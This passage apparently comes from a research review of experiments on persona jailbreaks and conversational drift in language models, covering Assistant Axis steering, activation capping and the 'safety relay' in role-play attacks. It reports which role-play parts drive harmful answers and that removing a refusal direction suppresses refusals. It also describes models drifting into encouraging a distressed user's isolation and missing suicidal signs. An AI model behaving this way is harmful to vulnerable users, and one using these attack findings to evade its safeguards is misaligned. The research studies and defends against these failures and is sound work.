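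Compliance would be worth measuring in both cases, because a model might stop refusing whether it adopts the persona of a devoted companion or a criminal. Zhong and Li found that their direction for a compliant persona had a cosine similarity of only −0.18 with the refusal direction in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. Becoming more compliant is therefore not simply the reverse of refusing, and a monitor that tracked only refusal could miss much of the change in either failure.

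## Experiments that alter the activations

Recording a model's activations can show that a low projection on the Assistant Axis accompanies bad behaviour, but not that the low projection causes it. To test for a cause, researchers change the activations while the model runs and see whether its behaviour changes. If persona jailbreaks and drift share a cause, the same change should weaken both.

### Steering along the Assistant Axis

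Lu and colleagues ran 1,100 trials per model using an existing collection of persona jailbreaks covering 44 kinds of harm. In each trial, a system prompt told the model to be someone likely to help with a harmful request, and a question then invited that help. Without steering, the three models gave harmful answers in 65.3% to 88.5% of trials, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when given the questions alone.

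The researchers then added a multiple of the axis to the activations at a middle layer at every token. Steering towards the Assistant made harmful answers much less common. Some models refused slightly more often, but in most cases the model still engaged with the question and gave a harmless answer. For example, when Llama was playing an extremist and was asked how to disrupt businesses that damage the environment, it suggested boycotts and reports to regulators.

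The steered model sometimes seems to misinterpret the request. For example, when Qwen was playing a hacker and was asked about avoiding detection, it recommended strong passwords and following company policy. Steering can evidently make an answer harmless without making the model identify the request as harmful.

Steering away from the Assistant raised the rate of harmful answers only slightly. Yoo and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they tested one role-play jailbreak on Qwen 3 32B in nine languages. Steering towards the Assistant at a strength of 0.75 cut the rate of clearly harmful help from 51.1% to 22.9%, while steering away from it at a strength of 0.5 raised the rate to 57.7%. A ceiling can't easily explain this, since a rate of 51% has plenty of room to rise. In log odds, each unit of steering had about three times as much effect towards the Assistant as away from it, although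 averaging over languages may distort that ratio. Perhaps the jailbreak had already moved the model so far from the Assistant that moving it further made little difference.

A stronger test of cause is to steer a model away from the Assistant when nobody is attacking it. Lu and colleagues did this with 50 ordinary roles, such as lawyer and debugger, which models usually accept while still calling themselves AI. Steered models more often claimed to be the character. Qwen invented birthplaces and years of professional experience, and strong steering made Llama and Gemma write in a mystical, theatrical style. So movement along the axis can weaken the Assistant's identity without a jailbreak. Lu and colleagues did not test whether it also makes a model encourage a distressed user to withdraw from other people.

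### Activation capping

Constant steering changes good replies as well as bad ones. Activation capping changes an activation only if its projection is below a threshold:

h ← h − v·min(⟨h,v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h,v⟩ is the projection of h on v, and τ (tau) is the threshold. Despite its name, the cap sets a lower limit on the projection. If τ = 2 and the projection is 0.5, the difference ⟨h,v⟩ − τ is −1.5, so the formula adds 1.5v and the projection rises to 2. If the projection is 3, the difference is positive, so the minimum is 0 and nothing changes.

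Capping changes an activation only along the axis. If v = (1, 0) and the minimum along it is 2, the activation (0.5, 7) becomes (2, 7). If a jailbreak raised the second number to 7, that part of its effect remains.

Lu and colleagues got the best trade-off between safety and ability by setting the threshold τ at the 25th percentile of projections in a large set of default and role-played responses. This is roughly the default Assistant's average, so many ordinary replies probably fall a little below it and capping gives them a small push. If so, Anthropic's description of capping as leaving most behaviour untouched would be true only in the sense that small pushes rarely matter. In the other languages Yoo and colleagues tested, Qwen's default replies fell below the English threshold, so capping would push them routinely.

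With the best settings, capping cut harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama (roughly 50% according to Anthropic's summary), with no overall loss on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the settings by their results on these same tests, so the figures may be slightly too favorable. None of the benchmarks measured fiction or harmless role-play, where users often want behavior that produces a low projection.

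### The same setting in drifting conversations

Lu and colleagues then applied the same settings to three conversations that had drifted into harm, two with Qwen and one with Llama. They replayed the user messages and had the capped models generate new replies.

In the conversation about consciousness, Qwen now hedged instead of confirming the user's theories, and encouraged healthier behaviour. It remained supportive of the user who was withdrawing from other people, but suggested contact with them. Llama also suggested talking to others, and identified the user's suicidal thoughts as signs of serious distress. These replies were clearly safer than the originals, though the researchers don't claim they were the best possible.

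This is the most direct published cross-test of the two failures. The researchers had chosen the layers and threshold based on results from jailbreaks and benchmarks, and the users in the drift conversations had not asked the model to play a criminal. The intervention could also have failed, since Lampinen and colleagues had found a case where the effect of steering reversed after a long conversation.

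But with only three conversations, a remedy that worked half the time would have a one-in-eight chance of succeeding in all of them. The researchers also picked these conversations because something had gone wrong in them. A model's replies vary from run to run, so some of the conversations might have gone better the second time even without capping. Running each one many times with and without the cap would show how much of the improvement was due to chance.

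The user messages were fixed, so the simulated users kept escalating even when the model's new replies encouraged them less. This makes the test harder and less realistic, since a real person might have calmed down or left.

The experiment also capped activations from the first reply, so out-of-character replies never built up in the transcript. It therefore shows that capping can prevent drift, but doesn't test whether capping can reverse it. A researcher could test this by taking a transcript that had already drifted and capping only the final reply. If that reply were still out of character, the text of the conversation would be sustaining the drift by some route that the cap doesn't block.

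### From a common remedy to a common cause

Capping would also prevent both failures if an instruction to play a criminal and a distressed user's emotional tone lowered the projection in the later layers by different routes. The three conversations would then support only the weaker claim that the two failures share an intermediate state, not that they share a cause.

The location of the cap fits this interpretation. Qwen has 64 layers, and Lu and colleagues measured its projection at a middle layer but capped layers 46 to 53. Computation runs from lower layers to higher ones, so the cap can't change what the middle layers compute from a given text. Yet when they capped Qwen in the insider-trading conversation, the initial drop in projection disappeared. If they measured it at the same middle layer as before, the drop can only have disappeared because the capped model wrote different words,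 which the middle layers then processed. Those layers must have processed the jailbreak prompt exactly as they did without the cap. The cap acted on a later step, which drifting conversations could reach by another path.

In *Many Are My Names*, steering any of several storytelling features moved a model in the same direction, away from the Assistant. An experimenter who saw only the movement could not tell which feature had caused it.

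The Bayesian account also predicts that steering could correct persona shifts with unrelated causes, because steering offsets the evidence for a persona wherever that evidence came from. This makes steering more useful as a defence, but it also means that correcting a shift by steering reveals little about what caused it.

Capping might also work by changing something broader than the Assistant's identity. Traits such as "grounded" and "transparent" are towards the Assistant end of the axis, while "dramatic", "enigmatic" and "subversive" are towards the other end. A less dramatic model would probably be safer with a distressed user and also worse at playing a villain, so capping could reduce both drift and jailbreaks even if they had little else in common.

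Capping doesn't correct every fault, however. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) applied it to a model fine-tuned to give advice. The capped model pushed back in 56–58% of the cases where it should have, compared with 57% without the cap. This counts somewhat against the idea that capping simply makes models more careful, though the cap would also have no effect if the model's projections were already above the threshold.

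A 60% reduction from capping would still leave jailbreak success rates of 65.3% to 88.5% at about 26% to 35%, many times the rate without a jailbreak. The threshold may be too low to stop every attack, or part of the attack may act through directions that the cap leaves alone, such as Zhong and Li's nearly perpendicular directions for compliance and refusal. Comparing these directions in the attacks that capping stopped and those it didn't would help separate the two explanations.

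### Recognising harm without refusing it

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, studied one such route. They placed harmful requests inside role-play text made up of a persona, a scenario, and closing instructions about the task and the form of the answer. Each harmful request had a harmless counterpart on the same topic. In four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the role-play lowered refusal rates from 41.0–99.4% to 0–10.4%.

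To see whether the models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, the researchers subtracted the average activation for the harmless requests from the average for the harmful ones. They did this at the words of the request and again at the tokens that open the model's answer. They then compared each difference under role-play, δ, with the same difference without role-play, r:

score = ⟨δ,r⟩ / ⟨r,r⟩

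If r is (4, 0) and δ is (3, 1), the score is 12/16 = 0.75, so three-quarters of the original distinction remains. If δ is (0.4, 1), the score is 0.1.

Three models kept refusing often enough under role-play to allow a comparison between refusals and answers. When role-play turned a refusal into an answer in these models, the score in the later layers was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but 0.09 to 0.14 at the start of the reply. The models apparently still detected the harm, but that information had little influence by the time they began to reply. Chowdhury and colleagues call the proposed link between the two points the safety relay. When the models kept refusing despite the role-play, the score at the start of the reply was still only 0.26 to 0.30, so a fairly weak signal can be enough for a refusal.

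The Llama and Qwen models had a system prompt calling them a helpful assistant in the tests without role-play but not in the tests with it, and this difference could account for some of the change. Gemma had no system prompt in either condition but showed the same pattern, with scores of 0.80 and 0.11.

The researchers next altered the activations at the start of the answer. Restoring the lost difference brought refusals back, to 100% in the best cases. Removing the corresponding direction from requests without role-play stopped up to 96.8% of refusals. The researchers used the same requests to find the directions and to measure their effects, so the highest figures are probably optimistic.

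In a closer study of Llama 3.1 8B, Chowdhury and colleagues recorded the outputs of three attention heads when the scenario was absent, then substituted those outputs when the scenario was present. The rate of harmful answers fell by 56.2 percentage points, while substituting the outputs of random groups of heads had no comparable effect. The reverse substitution raised the rate by only 20.5 points. The three heads therefore matter substantially to this attack but can't reproduce its full effect alone, and the researchers do not claim to have found the only circuit responsible. Most of the 258 requests in this test had also appeared in earlier stages of their research, so the test was not fully independent of that work.

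The persona added less to the attack than the scenario or the closing instructions did. Averaged over models and prompts, adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised harmful answers by 38.4 points, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised them by 53.7. Adding a persona to both raised them by a further 12.4, perhaps partly because there was less room left to rise. Much of a role-play jailbreak's success may therefore come from something other than a change of character. If the same is true of Lu and colleagues' jailbreaks, it could explain why many of them still worked under capping.

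Steering at the start of the answer was less selective than capping appears to be. Shifting the activations towards their average when the scenario is absent reduced harmful answers by 13 to 72 points, depending on the model, but it also increased refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. A remedy like this could suppress many failures just by making the model refuse more, so its success on two of them would be weak evidence that they share a cause.

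### Could drift weaken the same link?

When a user tells a chatbot about a lonely evening, the model has no harmful request to recognise or refuse. A break in the link between recognising harm and refusing therefore can't explain why the model begins to present itself as the user's only companion. That part of drift needs another explanation, such as a change in the model's character or a tendency to please the user.

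Role-play text can produce harmful answers without a harmful request. In one set of tests on Llama 3.1 8B, 31.4% of answers to harmless counterparts of harmful requests still contained harmful help. But the surrounding text described a simulated attack, which could have supplied the harmful theme by itself, and ordinary conversations rarely contain anything similar.

The relay could matter later, when a distressed user says something that should change the model's response. In Lu and colleagues' conversation, Llama failed to respond to signs of a mental health emergency. It may not have recognised the signs, or it may have recognised them without changing its reply. Only the second resembles what Chowdhury and colleagues found in attacks.

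Their method could distinguish the two. A researcher would write pairs of messages that differ only in whether they contain a warning sign, and place each pair at the end of a drifted conversation and in a new chat. If the difference in activations in the drifted conversation stayed strong at the message but faded at the start of the reply, drift would be weakening a similar link. If it had already faded at the message, the model would be failing to recognise the danger. The right response in these cases is usually concern and practical help, so the study would need to measure that instead of refusal.

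### Remedies tested on only one failure

Few other interventions come close to a cross-test. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports steering Llama 3.3 70B over several turns to counter dishonesty and dismissiveness, but the researchers had deliberately induced these behaviors, so the conversations were not unprompted drift. Steering for many turns also caused a problem with one method, which kept pushing the activations far beyond their normal position. By the ninth turn, the model's replies to the dismissiveness prompts had become much more repetitive.

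Written reminders have reduced drift in coding sessions, and written warnings have blocked many-shot jailbreaks, but different researchers tested them with different wording. Tests of such remedies also need a placebo. In *ContextEcho*, the reminder improved models' compliance with strict formatting rules by 8.1 percentage points, but a similarly structured message that did not mention the model's identity worked just as well.

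A suitable control for activation capping would be a cap along an unrelated direction that changes the activations by the same amount. Yoo and colleagues included a random direction in their steering tests on jailbreaks, but Lu and colleagues report no such control for the three drift conversations.
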